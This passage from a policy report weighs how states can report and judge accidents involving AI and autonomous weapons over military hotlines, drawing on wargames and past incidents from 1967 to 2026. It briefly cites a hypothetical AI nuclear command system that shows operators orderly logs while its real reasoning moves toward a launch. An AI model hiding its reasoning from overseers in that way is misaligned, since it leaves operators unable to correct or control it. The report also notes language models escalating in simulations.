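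| Wreckage | The equipment matches the message | It carries a weapon or sensors that the owner did not mention |
| Earlier notifications | The owner had announced the patrol and its route | The owner usually announces patrols but not this one |

None of these checks settles the matter alone. A spy drone can fly in a straight line, and a faulty drone can circle a base because its software has misidentified the runway as its own. As with messages, the value of a check depends on how much more often its result follows accidents than probes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the owner's other drones land within ten minutes in 90% of accidents but only 30% of probes. Seeing them land would triple the odds of an accident, raising its probability from 69% after a bare denial to 87%.

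The neighbour should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the estimate based on the full message already assumes that the stated course is correct, a radar track that confirms the course should not raise the estimate. A track that contradicts the course should lower it sharply, unless the owner warned that the drone might turn.

According to CNAS, outsiders can observe an uncrewed system's position, speed and markings, sometimes whether it is armed, and what it broadcasts, which they can compare with data from other sensors. They can't readily tell whether software or a remote pilot is steering it, or what rules it has been programmed to follow in an emergency. The receiving state can therefore check most of the useful information in a message about an out-of-control drone, but it has almost no way to check during the incident whether AI was responsible.

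Ownership can be hard to establish, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries and contractors operate some systems for governments. A neighbour that recovers a wrecked drone may learn who built it but not who sent it. A prompt message admitting ownership helps, because the state that sends it gives up the option of denying that the drone is its own.

CNAS also recommends giving uncrewed systems a way to signal loss of control. The receiving state could confirm that a drone was transmitting the signal but not that its owner had lost control, and a state could switch the signal on during a deliberate probe. The signal would be more credible if later reports had confirmed the owner's earlier uses of it.

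Predictable behaviour in normal times also makes a failure easier to recognise. If a state's drones always keep 20 km from the border, one that suddenly crosses it looks more like a fault than it would if they routinely crossed. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran a tabletop exercise set in a future South China Sea crisis, with large fleets of uncrewed vessels and aircraft on both sides. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these systems even if China does not. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would then at least not add to the confusion.

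### Do unexplained AI failures destroy trust?

Fujimoto and Benz argued in 2026 that a claim of malfunction raises particular problems when the malfunction is in AI. They start from AI policy researcher Chris Meserole's remark that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm the situation if one state's military AI caused an accident that looked like aggression. States normally clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. This can fail with AI because engineers often cannot explain a malfunction or fix it reliably. A state that can neither explain what happened nor guarantee that it won't recur "severely erodes interstate trust". They conclude that states need communication protocols suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

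They are right that AI failures are hard to explain. Owners may also misunderstand what their own systems are doing. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators orderly logs while its actual reasoning is heading towards a launch. A government that relied on such logs could pass on a false explanation in good faith.

The step from there to a loss of trust is weaker, and they offer no data for it. In the probability example, the full message raised the probability that the flight was an accident to 94% without giving any cause. The neighbour mainly wants to know whether anyone ordered the flight. The drone's course, the halt in other flights and the offer to let the neighbour shoot the drone down are all evidence about this.

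A missing explanation can also mean different things depending on the type of weapon. Suppose a neighbour has heard only a bare denial, and its estimate stands at 69%. Three months later, it either gets a convincing explanation or doesn't. With an older weapon that follows fixed rules, suppose 90% of honest owners can produce one and 20% of probers can fake one. With an AI weapon, suppose only 30% of honest owners can explain the failure, while the figure for probers is still 20%.

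| | With a convincing explanation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon with fixed rules | 91% | 22% |
| AI weapon | 77% | 66% |

If the neighbour knows that AI failures are hard to explain, a missing explanation only lowers its estimate of the chance of an accident from 69% to 66%. The main harm is that an honest owner is less likely to be able to convince the neighbour. With the older weapon, honest owners could usually give a good explanation, which would have raised the estimate to 91%. Dishonest owners also benefit, because they can now plausibly say "we don't know why the software did that".

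The argument that it could happen again is stronger. A neighbouring state may believe the owner's claim that the crossing was an accident and still object to armed drones that stray across the border for reasons nobody understands.

Instead of promising anything about the software, the owner can promise to keep the drones farther back, or to fly them near the border only with a working radio link. The neighbour can check the distance by radar, and the promise is more credible because the owner gives up some surveillance by keeping the drones back. This works for patrols in peacetime but would be less useful for an automated air defence system, which has to stay near what it defends.

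Fujimoto and Benz are probably right that unexplained failures damage relations between rivals, but whether they do so "severely" depends on how often the failures happen and what the owner does afterwards. Their recommendation to set up communication first doesn't depend on the damage being severe. Armies have already fielded weapons of this kind, so it is too late to set up communication before deployment.

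### Wargames and surveys

The best experiments on uncrewed aircraft in a crisis study the state that owns the aircraft, and they bear on whether its neighbour should believe it when it says "we will not respond". For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

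All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of the three striking teams all being in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35. Teams that lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one officer's team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

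Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers on a similar scenario, with five possible responses from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The survey makes the result of the small wargame more believable, although all the officers were American.

A neighbour can therefore place some trust in an owner's promise not to retaliate for the loss of a drone. But these players lost an aircraft to a hostile act in friendly airspace, and nobody had to decide whether a malfunction was genuine. Lin-Greenberg cautions that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, and found in another wargame that states may be more willing to shoot at drones because they expect little retaliation. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he notes that widespread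 drone use has often not led to the escalation people expected, but has also made military action more common. With more flights, owners will have more accidents to explain.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) used a scenario closer to an AI accident. The researchers gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, the role of senior American officials during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using an AI system that could run a carrier group's defences. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others 95–99%, and also varied how well the crew had trained. In the scenario, the president then used the system regardless of the teams' recommendations, and a destroyer in its network fired on Chinese maritime militia boats, causing heavy casualties. The teams knew that the weapon had not performed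 as intended and had to plan what to do next.

Neither accuracy nor training had a significant effect on the experts' choices in the first round. In the second round, their choices differed depending on whether China was seeking to escalate or to keep the status quo. This suggests that a receiver's reaction can affect what the owner does after an accident, and vice versa. Teams that had chosen aggressive options before the accident chose them again 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones. The researchers counted intelligence gathering and deterrence as aggressive, so these figures are less alarming than they look.

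The teams could choose diplomacy, but they did not write a message to Beijing, and nobody played a Chinese officer deciding whether to believe one. The researchers also had language models play the game. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, so models of that generation would have been poor substitutes for suspicious officers in a test of hotline messages.

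*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, which could make a later accident harder to explain. If a state has just warned its rival by giving its weapons more freedom to fire, the rival may reasonably hold it responsible when one fires, even if nobody chose the target.

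RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. If the receiving state lets software interpret the message or recommend a response, the software could miss an attempt to calm the conflict. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which all five language models tested as national decision-makers showed some initial escalation. Those models are now several generations old, but a receiving state should still have a person read the message.

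In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that a rival's level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy. This is weak evidence that AI alone does not make officials much more suspicious, but the games were not about accidents.

Surveys of the public cover mistakes by a country's own weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, which varied the machine's autonomy and measured how much people blamed the drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects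 on support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Public opinion could limit how forgiving a government can be, but we can't infer from people's dislike of risky weapons whether they would believe a rival's apology for an accident.

None of these studies tested whether a receiving team would believe a hotline message about an AI fault. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Officers would estimate the chance that a border crossing was an accident. They would then be randomly assigned to receive no message, a bare denial or a full message, and would estimate the chance again before choosing a response. Researchers could later tell half of those who got the full message that the cause was a broken gyroscope, and the other half that it was an AI error nobody could explain. The results would show how strongly officers react to each message, and whether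 an unexplained AI fault reduces trust as much as Fujimoto and Benz expect. Researchers would still have to study real incidents to learn how often states lie about accidents.

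## What happened when states called, called late or did not answer

Most of the best-documented incidents did not involve AI. They are still useful evidence, because an air defence officer faces the same decision whether a drone strayed because of a software fault, a jammer or a typing error. They are much weaker evidence of whether a rival would accept the explanation that an AI navigation model had confused two valleys.

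### The USS Liberty, June 1967

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, killing 34 of its crew. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. The Soviet navy was watching the American fleet, and Moscow could have concluded from the flight that the United States was entering the war against Egypt.

President Johnson used the leaders' hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel had apparently attacked the ship by mistake and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Johnson asked Kosygin to tell the Egyptians, and Kosygin replied that the message had gone to President Nasser.

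Johnson's message is close to what a state should send after an accident with an AI weapon, except that he was explaining an order and did not have to persuade anyone that a machine had acted without one.

### India's missile, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan, very probably a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 18:43. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. It damaged property but hurt nobody.

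India did not use the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs). Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported that Indian air force officials instead shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches. It also reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so this is less certain than the timeline. Pakistan also reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases on high alert.

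Pakistan described the Indian missile launch at a press conference on 10 March 2022. India first explained it publicly on 11 March, about 48 hours after the launch. India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The next day Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022). Pakistan also asked why India had not activated the hotline, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *India’s Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan Raises Alarm*, and why India had waited to acknowledge the launch until Pakistan had gone public, according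 to Dawn.

Indian officials then changed their explanation and began to attribute the launch to human error after the air force convened a court of inquiry. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, according to *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (Kadidal, 2022). The air force eventually told a Delhi court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (Editorji, 2024).

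The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a financial reason to blame human error rather than a malfunction. Six weeks before the accident, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. The second explanation may still be true, and the detail about the connectors supports it. But a suspicious neighbour will notice that the new explanation suits India as a seller of the missile.

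India would have found it very hard to call before the missile crashed, less than seven minutes after Pakistan detected it. A call could have helped in the hours afterwards, when Pakistani officers were deciding what to do and may have misunderstood the missile's flight. They had first detected it near Sirsa, but Indian officials said it took off near Ambala, some 175 km away. India could have told them the launch site without knowing what caused the launch.

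India and Pakistan had agreed to give each other at least 72 hours' warning of ballistic missile tests (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The agreement did not cover this launch because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and India could not give advance notice of an accident. A rule based on effects, such as "report any missile that crosses the border", would have covered it.

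An Indian government lawyer later told the court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The lawyer was defending the dismissal of one of the officers and so had reason to stress the danger, but governments rarely admit this about their own accidents.

### The drone that crashed in Zagreb

A day after the Indian accident, a Soviet-made Tu-141 reconnaissance drone flew out of Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. It damaged parked cars but injured nobody. Croatian investigators found remains of an aerial bomb in the wreckage. Ukraine and Russia both denied that the drone was theirs.

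The important line of communication here should have been the one between allies. The drone spent more than half an hour over Hungary. Hungary, Romania and Croatia all belong to NATO, which said afterwards that its air defence system had tracked the flight. Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, complained that NATO had reacted only after journalists asked questions.

Paragraph 17 did not help Croatia because it relies on the drone's owner to report. An owner that denies the drone is its own will not call, and one that doesn't know where the drone has gone can say little. States along the drone's path can still warn the next state. In a regional agreement on AI weapons, states could agree to pass on the course of any unidentified drone they track, even if they don't know who sent it.

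### The aircraft collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American crew sent distress calls, got no answer and landed their damaged plane at a military airfield on Hainan without permission. China detained the 24 crew members.

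The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take the embassy's calls. Prueher got a meeting with an assistant foreign minister that evening. A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but it played no part in settling the matter.

The governments disagreed about the cause from the start. The American pilot said the EP-3 had been flying straight on autopilot, while China said the plane had turned suddenly into the fighter. After 11 days the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it did not accept blame for the collision. China then released the crew.

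The dispute remained contained, but the unanswered calls left the United States without news of its crew for many hours, during which it had to guess what China intended. In a similar crisis over an uncrewed aircraft, there would be no crew to hold hostage, but also no crew who could say what the aircraft was doing.

### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska and later drifted across the continental United States. American diplomats raised it with the Chinese embassy on 1 February. On 3 February China's foreign ministry expressed regret and described the balloon as a civilian airship used mainly for weather research. It said the airship had limited ability to steer and that winds had blown it far off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down off South Carolina the next day.

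China refused a hotline call that Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin made immediately after the shoot-down. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

China publicly said, in effect, that it had lost control of the balloon, and Washington did not believe it. American officials later told reporters that wind may have carried the balloon over the mainland unexpectedly. That June, the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. China could therefore have been right about the wind while misdescribing the balloon's purpose, and its doubtful account of the purpose discredited the rest of its message.

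Five weeks later, Austin spoke to Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, the day after the Russian fighter hit the American drone over the Black Sea. American weapons were killing Russian soldiers in Ukraine at the time, so bad relations alone do not explain why China refused. CNAS argues that Beijing treats military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, even though they are most useful when relations are at their worst.

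### Poland and the Belarusian warning

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. It was the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones in allied airspace during the war in Ukraine. Many of the drones seem to have been cheap decoys without explosives.

Belarus is Russia's ally, and some of the drones came through its airspace. Its chief of the general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that Belarusian forces had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania during the night and warned them of approaching drones. He said that electronic jamming had thrown some drones off course and that Belarus had shot several down. Poland's top general, Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed the warning to Poland and said it had been useful.

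Poland used the technical information but rejected the explanation. When Donald Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said it was not. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and offered to discuss the matter, but only after the shooting.

Jamming could have diverted one or two drones, but 20 in one night are hard to blame on it. The warning helped even though its explanation was doubtful. Officers on both sides used the contact despite very bad relations between Poland and Belarus. Poland closed the border two days later.

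In November 2015, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey said the pilot had ignored repeated warnings. Kulesa, Frear and Raynova (2016) note in *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that similar incidents had preceded it. Russian jets had violated Turkish airspace in early October, and Turkey had shot down a Russian-made drone that month. NATO and Russia had no agreed mechanism for managing such encounters. After the shoot-down, Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey and broke off military contacts when they might have been most useful.

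### A text message in South Korea

In July 2026 South Korea prepared to intercept an unidentified aircraft near its border with North Korea. It was an American military drone, and the Americans had told a South Korean officer about the flight the day before.

Xinhua's *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (2026) reports that, according to South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Americans sent the plan by text message to an official in the army corps responsible for the area. The rules required a formal written request to one of two operations commands. The official replied that there was no restriction and told no one else, thinking the drone would fly low enough for the corps to approve the flight on its own. It flew higher, and the commands monitoring the airspace did not know about the flight. The Korea Times' *US drone mix-up caused by communication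 error at working level* (2026) also attributes the mix-up to working-level staff.

The two allies share a command structure and have planned together for decades. The message arrived on time and the recipient answered it. If this can happen between them, two rivals should not assume that a named contact will get a warning to the people with the missiles.

### The India–Pakistan line in May 2025

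On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. The four days of fighting that followed tested a long-established hotline in a crisis that both governments had chosen to enter.

*Missiles, drones and airstrikes, until a sudden ceasefire* (Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues, 2025) reports that India's Director General of Military Operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes. Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the approach and warned of a severe response. The Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor* quotes Ghai as saying he wanted to explain India's "compulsions to strike at the heart of terror". Pakistan's response is not very surprising, since the call was meant to justify an attack. A state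 receiving a call about a lost drone would have something to gain by listening.

Public statements added to the confusion. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Pakistan appears to have sent drones against Indian targets on the night of 7 May but denied it. India hit Pakistani air defence sites the next morning and called this a response of the same kind and intensity. Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw the strikes as new Indian aggression. A private message between generals could not have corrected that belief. Some members of Pakistan's elite were privately complaining that their government should already have hit back. A government that reports an AI accident over a hotline while denying it in public could put the other side's leaders under similar pressure.

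On 10 May, after each side had struck the other's air bases, the Pakistani DGMO sent Ghai a message on the hotline. IANS's *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India* reports that they spoke at 15:35 and agreed to stop firing. Each side almost immediately accused the other of violations. The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025) reports that India sent Pakistan a hotline message about the alleged violations.

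India and Pakistan still dispute who asked for the ceasefire. Pakistan's military spokesman said that Pakistan never requested one and was responding to an earlier Indian request, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan never requested ceasefire* (2025). In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, said that Pakistan asked and India made it wait, because India wanted to achieve its military objectives first and had already planned more waves of strikes. The line was working throughout, and the delay was partly deliberate. Chauhan added in Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026) that India had aimed to deliver the final strike in any escalation.

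India and Pakistan also communicated through channels other than the DGMO hotline. Vice President JD Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 9 May, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to leaders in both countries. The Stimson Center describes the United States as the "crisis communicator of choice" for both countries. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under pressure*, concludes that the ceasefire cannot be credited to the DGMO line alone. According to Dawn, Pakistan's most senior general later said the hotline had been the only line of contact between the two countries, but Yousaf (2025), in *Pakistan, India NSAs establish contact*, had reported during the fighting that their national security advisers were also talking.

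States sometimes use such channels to warn rather than reassure each other. During the February 2019 crisis, India's national security adviser used a secure line to tell Pakistan's intelligence chief that India was ready to escalate, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kashmir conflict*.

The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani generals' offices was working in both 2022 and 2025. India did not use it for an accident in 2022, but the two offices used it to convey the terms of a ceasefire in 2025. The difference was whether a government wanted to talk and had someone assigned to do it.

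### Stray drones in 2026

The Baltic incursions were part of a wider pattern in 2026. In August, a drone crashed in an uninhabited part of Romania's Tulcea county (Singsit, *Drone enters Romanian airspace and crashes in Tulcea near Ukraine border*, 2026). In September, another crashed after four minutes in Romanian airspace, after F-16s had taken off to intercept it (Militarnyi, *Drone Crashes in Romania Near Ukrainian Border, F-16s Scrambled for Interception*, 2026). Even the faster procedure in the invented example needs six minutes to deliver a warning, so the owner of such a drone would have to call while it was still approaching the border.

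Moldova closed its airspace that month because of a drone, delaying President Zelenskyy's flight to Norway, according to Scripps News' *Drone incident forces delay of Zelenskyy's flight* (2026). After a drone entered Lithuania on 15 September, Lrytas' *Neidentifikuoti dangaus taikiniai* (2026) said that onlookers naturally suspect a planned provocation, a reconnaissance mission or a test of how fast air defences react, and that all three are realistic in the region.

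In July a Russian strike drone with a real-time control link crossed into Romania, which the spokesman for Ukraine's air force considered suspicious, according to UNN's *Ігнат вказав на підозрілий момент із російським дроном* (2026). An operator with a live link may be able to see the drone straying and turn it round, so the link suggests that the crossing was not an accident. It doesn't prove this, because the link could also have failed and Ukraine has an interest in presenting such flights as deliberate.

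Nobody has publicly confirmed an AI fault as the cause of any of these incursions. This is weak evidence that AI is working properly, because the country where a drone crashes usually has only the wreck, and the owner, who has the flight records, often says nothing. For now, the case for hotlines for AI weapons rests on accidents with other causes.

### How lines fail, and what supporters answer

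India's failure to call Pakistan after an accidental missile launch in 2022 is the simplest case. The Hudson Institute published a warning that, in other circumstances, an accidental launch without immediate notice could have started a war. Supporters of hotlines can argue for better procedures, since the air force officials who shut down the missile systems were doing urgent and necessary work, and someone else should have been responsible for telephoning Pakistan. But a procedure helps only a government that wants to call. If India was hoping Pakistan would not work out what had happened, assigning someone to call would have changed little.

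A late call may still prevent retaliation, but the Indian case suggests that reassurance loses value quickly. India explained the launch publicly on 11 March, after two days in which nobody had called Pakistan, and the Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on alert until 13:00 on 14 March. The silence may have contributed to the long alert, though Pakistan may also have had other reasons for it.

The usual advice for avoiding a wrong first explanation is to leave the cause out of the first message. India could have reported an accidental launch on the first evening without mentioning the connectors, because Pakistan did not need to know about them to decide whether to fire back. This advice is harder to follow when journalists and a rival's generals are demanding a cause.

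**A contact without authority**

The South Korean official could answer the Americans but did not alert the people who might fire. Kulesa and colleagues recommend that states make sure their own armed forces know and apply existing agreements, which would have prevented this mix-up. Sometimes the difficulty is finding a counterpart. Open's *The All-Weather Hotline* quotes a former Indian Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) who described the line to Pakistan as "not defined in books, but effective in practice". China has no officer equivalent to the DGMO, so India communicates with it through local commanders and interpreters. Two states can solve this by agreeing which desks will handle calls, whatever the rank of the people there.

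Refusing a call as a political signal is a harder problem to fix. China declined Austin's call in 2023 because accepting it would have implied that the relationship was better than Beijing wanted to suggest. One option is to leave accident messages to duty officers, whose calls have little political meaning. The Belarusian warning fits this idea, since officers exchanged positions while their governments were quarrelling. The weapon's owner can also send the facts in writing, which doesn't require anyone to pick up. But a government can order its duty officers to stop answering too. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

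**Severed links.** A government can cut a line, as Russia did with Turkey, or an attack can destroy it. Backup cables solve only the second problem. A third party can carry messages instead, as the United States did between India and Pakistan in 2025, but this takes time and requires an outsider that both sides trust and that is paying attention. On 8 May Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". A third party is a poor substitute for a direct line when a drone will arrive in ten minutes, but it might do better in the following hours, when leaders are choosing a response.

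Most of these replies depend on somebody having prepared, which is encouraging because governments can prepare cheaply. The exceptions are when a government would rather not talk. An honest owner can then do little except send the message anyway, by every route it has.

### Do hotlines reduce escalation?

Comparative research on this is thin. Most of the evidence comes from histories of particular crises and from work on confidence-building measures in general.

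CNAS reviewed the history of such measures and concluded that successful ones are rare. Its best example of a success is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. The two navies had repeatedly harassed each other in the years before the agreement. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet destroyers twice in two days in May 1967. After the agreement, collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, although Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ships in the 1980s.

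The agreement also included rules on how ships should behave, so the drop in harassment can't be credited to communication alone. Relations were also improving in 1972, which might have reduced the harassment anyway. The effect of communication is just as hard to separate out in the agreements between India and China on their disputed border. CNAS suggests that these agreements may have limited the deaths in the clashes of 2020, when soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. If so, the deaths were limited by the rules about weapons rather than by a telephone line.

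Rules can also be useful even when they fail to prevent a collision. In September 2026 an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the north Arabian Sea, and India accused the Pakistani ship of breaching Article 10 of a 1991 agreement between the two countries, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). The agreement gave India a specific rule to cite in its protest, and protesting was calmer than many other responses open to it.

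By 2016, some NATO members had bilateral agreements with Russia on dangerous incidents. Poland and Romania did not, and neither did Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. It is hard to tell from comparing these countries whether the agreements reduced dangerous incidents. Russian aircraft made dangerous passes at ships of the United States, which had such an agreement, and at planes from Sweden, which had none. Russia may also have chosen its targets for reasons unrelated to the agreements.

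States tend to set up hotlines with the rivals they fear most, which biases any simple comparison of pairs of states with and without hotlines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 hostile pairs have hotlines and 80 friendlier pairs do not. A hotline cuts each hostile pair's chance of a clash in a given decade from 40% to 30%. Each friendlier pair has a 5% chance. A researcher would find clashes in about 30% of the pairs with hotlines and 5% of those without, and might conclude that hotlines are dangerous, even though they prevented two clashes on average.

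Escalation is also rare, so a hotline's effect is easy to miss. Suppose a hotline halved the risk of serious escalation, from one incident in 50 to one in 100. Researchers would need about 2,300 incidents with a hotline and another 2,300 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard. The European Leadership Network documented a little over 60 close encounters between Russia and Western states and their partners in the year from March 2014. At that rate, collecting 4,600 incidents would take about 77 years.

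Researchers can instead examine individual crises, but then they have to judge what would have happened without the call. When a call works, two officers talk for a few minutes and the crisis doesn't escalate. Their governments may keep the record secret for decades, and each has reasons to claim the credit or deny that it needed help. India and Pakistan disagreed about who had requested the ceasefire in May 2025, even though the fighting was public and both generals could be asked.

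Hotlines could also do harm. CNAS warns that in a crisis, one side may treat a breach of a confidence-building measure as a reason to escalate. An unanswered call could have the same effect if a caller who expected a reply assumes the worst. The incidents above offer little sign of this. China's refusals in 2001 and 2023 annoyed Washington but did not lead it to use more force.

Calls gave other governments useful facts in 1967 and 2025. Because no call came in 2022, Pakistan spent two days guessing about a missile from a nuclear-armed rival. No case proves that a call prevented a war. But a duty desk costs very little compared with the weapons whose accidents its staff would explain, so it would be worth having even if it prevented a war only very rarely.

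## Why states outside the OSCE region are urged to build similar lines

India, Pakistan, China, Japan, the two Koreas, Israel and Iran do not belong to the OSCE, so paragraph 17 neither requires them to report hazardous incidents nor gives them a list of contacts. Many face a rival across a short border or a disputed sea. Miotto advises such states to set up crisis hotlines or similar measures of their own.

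### The argument for lines elsewhere

Weapons with considerable autonomy are already in service in Asia and the Middle East. Israel's Harpy munition circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Israel has exported the Harpy to China, India and South Korea, among others. CNAS considers some munitions of this kind virtually indistinguishable from lethal autonomous weapons, and expects a growing share of uncrewed systems to become autonomous.

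Rivals in these regions often have no agreed duty to explain an incident. India and Pakistan are a partial exception. Under a 1991 agreement, a state whose military aircraft accidentally violate the other's airspace must investigate promptly and inform the other's air force of the results. This duty resembles the one in paragraph 17, but it requires the results of an inquiry, not a first warning. India did not call Pakistan quickly when an Indian missile crossed the border in 2022, though it is debatable whether the agreement covers missiles.

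The United States and Iran had no such agreement in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off. Exchanging position data might not have settled who was right, but it would have let both governments compare their records of the drone's path before anyone considered strikes.

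States can set up a hotline even while they disagree about almost everything else about AI weapons. A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But when the UN's review conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva in November, it was unclear whether binding negotiations would begin (EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026). *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, a UNIDIR study (Puscas, 2024), found that states with very different aims in these talks have all supported confidence-building measures. Some insist that such measures must not replace a treaty.

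A hotline also doesn't require anyone to inspect software, which Miotto thinks rivals are unlikely to allow.

Miotto also wants these states to exchange information on their budgets and doctrines for military AI, demonstrate new weapons, and share and discuss incident data. These measures would help a neighbour interpret a message about a lost drone, but only the hotline can deliver the message while the drone is still flying.

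### Egel's template

Egel, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, argued in January 2021 that the OSCE should develop measures for partially autonomous weapons, which other regions could then copy. The OSCE's members included seven of the ten largest arms producers, so its rules would be influential. China is not a member, but Egel thought an OSCE template could make it easier to reach a global agreement that included China.

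Egel cites the OSCE's work on small arms and cyber security as precedents. The OSCE began exchanging information on small arms after adopting principles on arms transfers in 1993, and Egel credits these exchanges with helping to make the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 possible. The OSCE's cyber measures of 2013 and 2016 served as a template for states and organisations elsewhere.

Cyber security is the better precedent for hotlines because contact lists were among the measures that spread. The OSCE asked its members to name cyber contacts, and the Organization of American States and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, also adopted contact lists. The United Nations followed with its global directory. Very different regions thus found a contact list acceptable, though the other organizations were not necessarily copying the OSCE, since UN expert groups were recommending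 cyber contacts during the same years.

In the essay, Egel called for a register of autonomous weapons, exchanges of information on human control and doctrine, and visits to watch the weapons in training, but did not propose a hotline. The register alone would be a large undertaking, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 381 types of such weapons in 2017. These measures require much more openness than a hotline does.

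Egel wrote a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and expected the OSCE to lead. The Vienna Document still doesn't cover military AI, so other regions have no finished OSCE template for AI weapons. They can still copy the document's paragraph 17 and the OSCE's cyber contact list.

### Which lines already exist

Governments rarely publish test results for their lines, so the table gives public evidence of use. Some of this evidence is several years old, and none of it proves that an officer would answer a call today.

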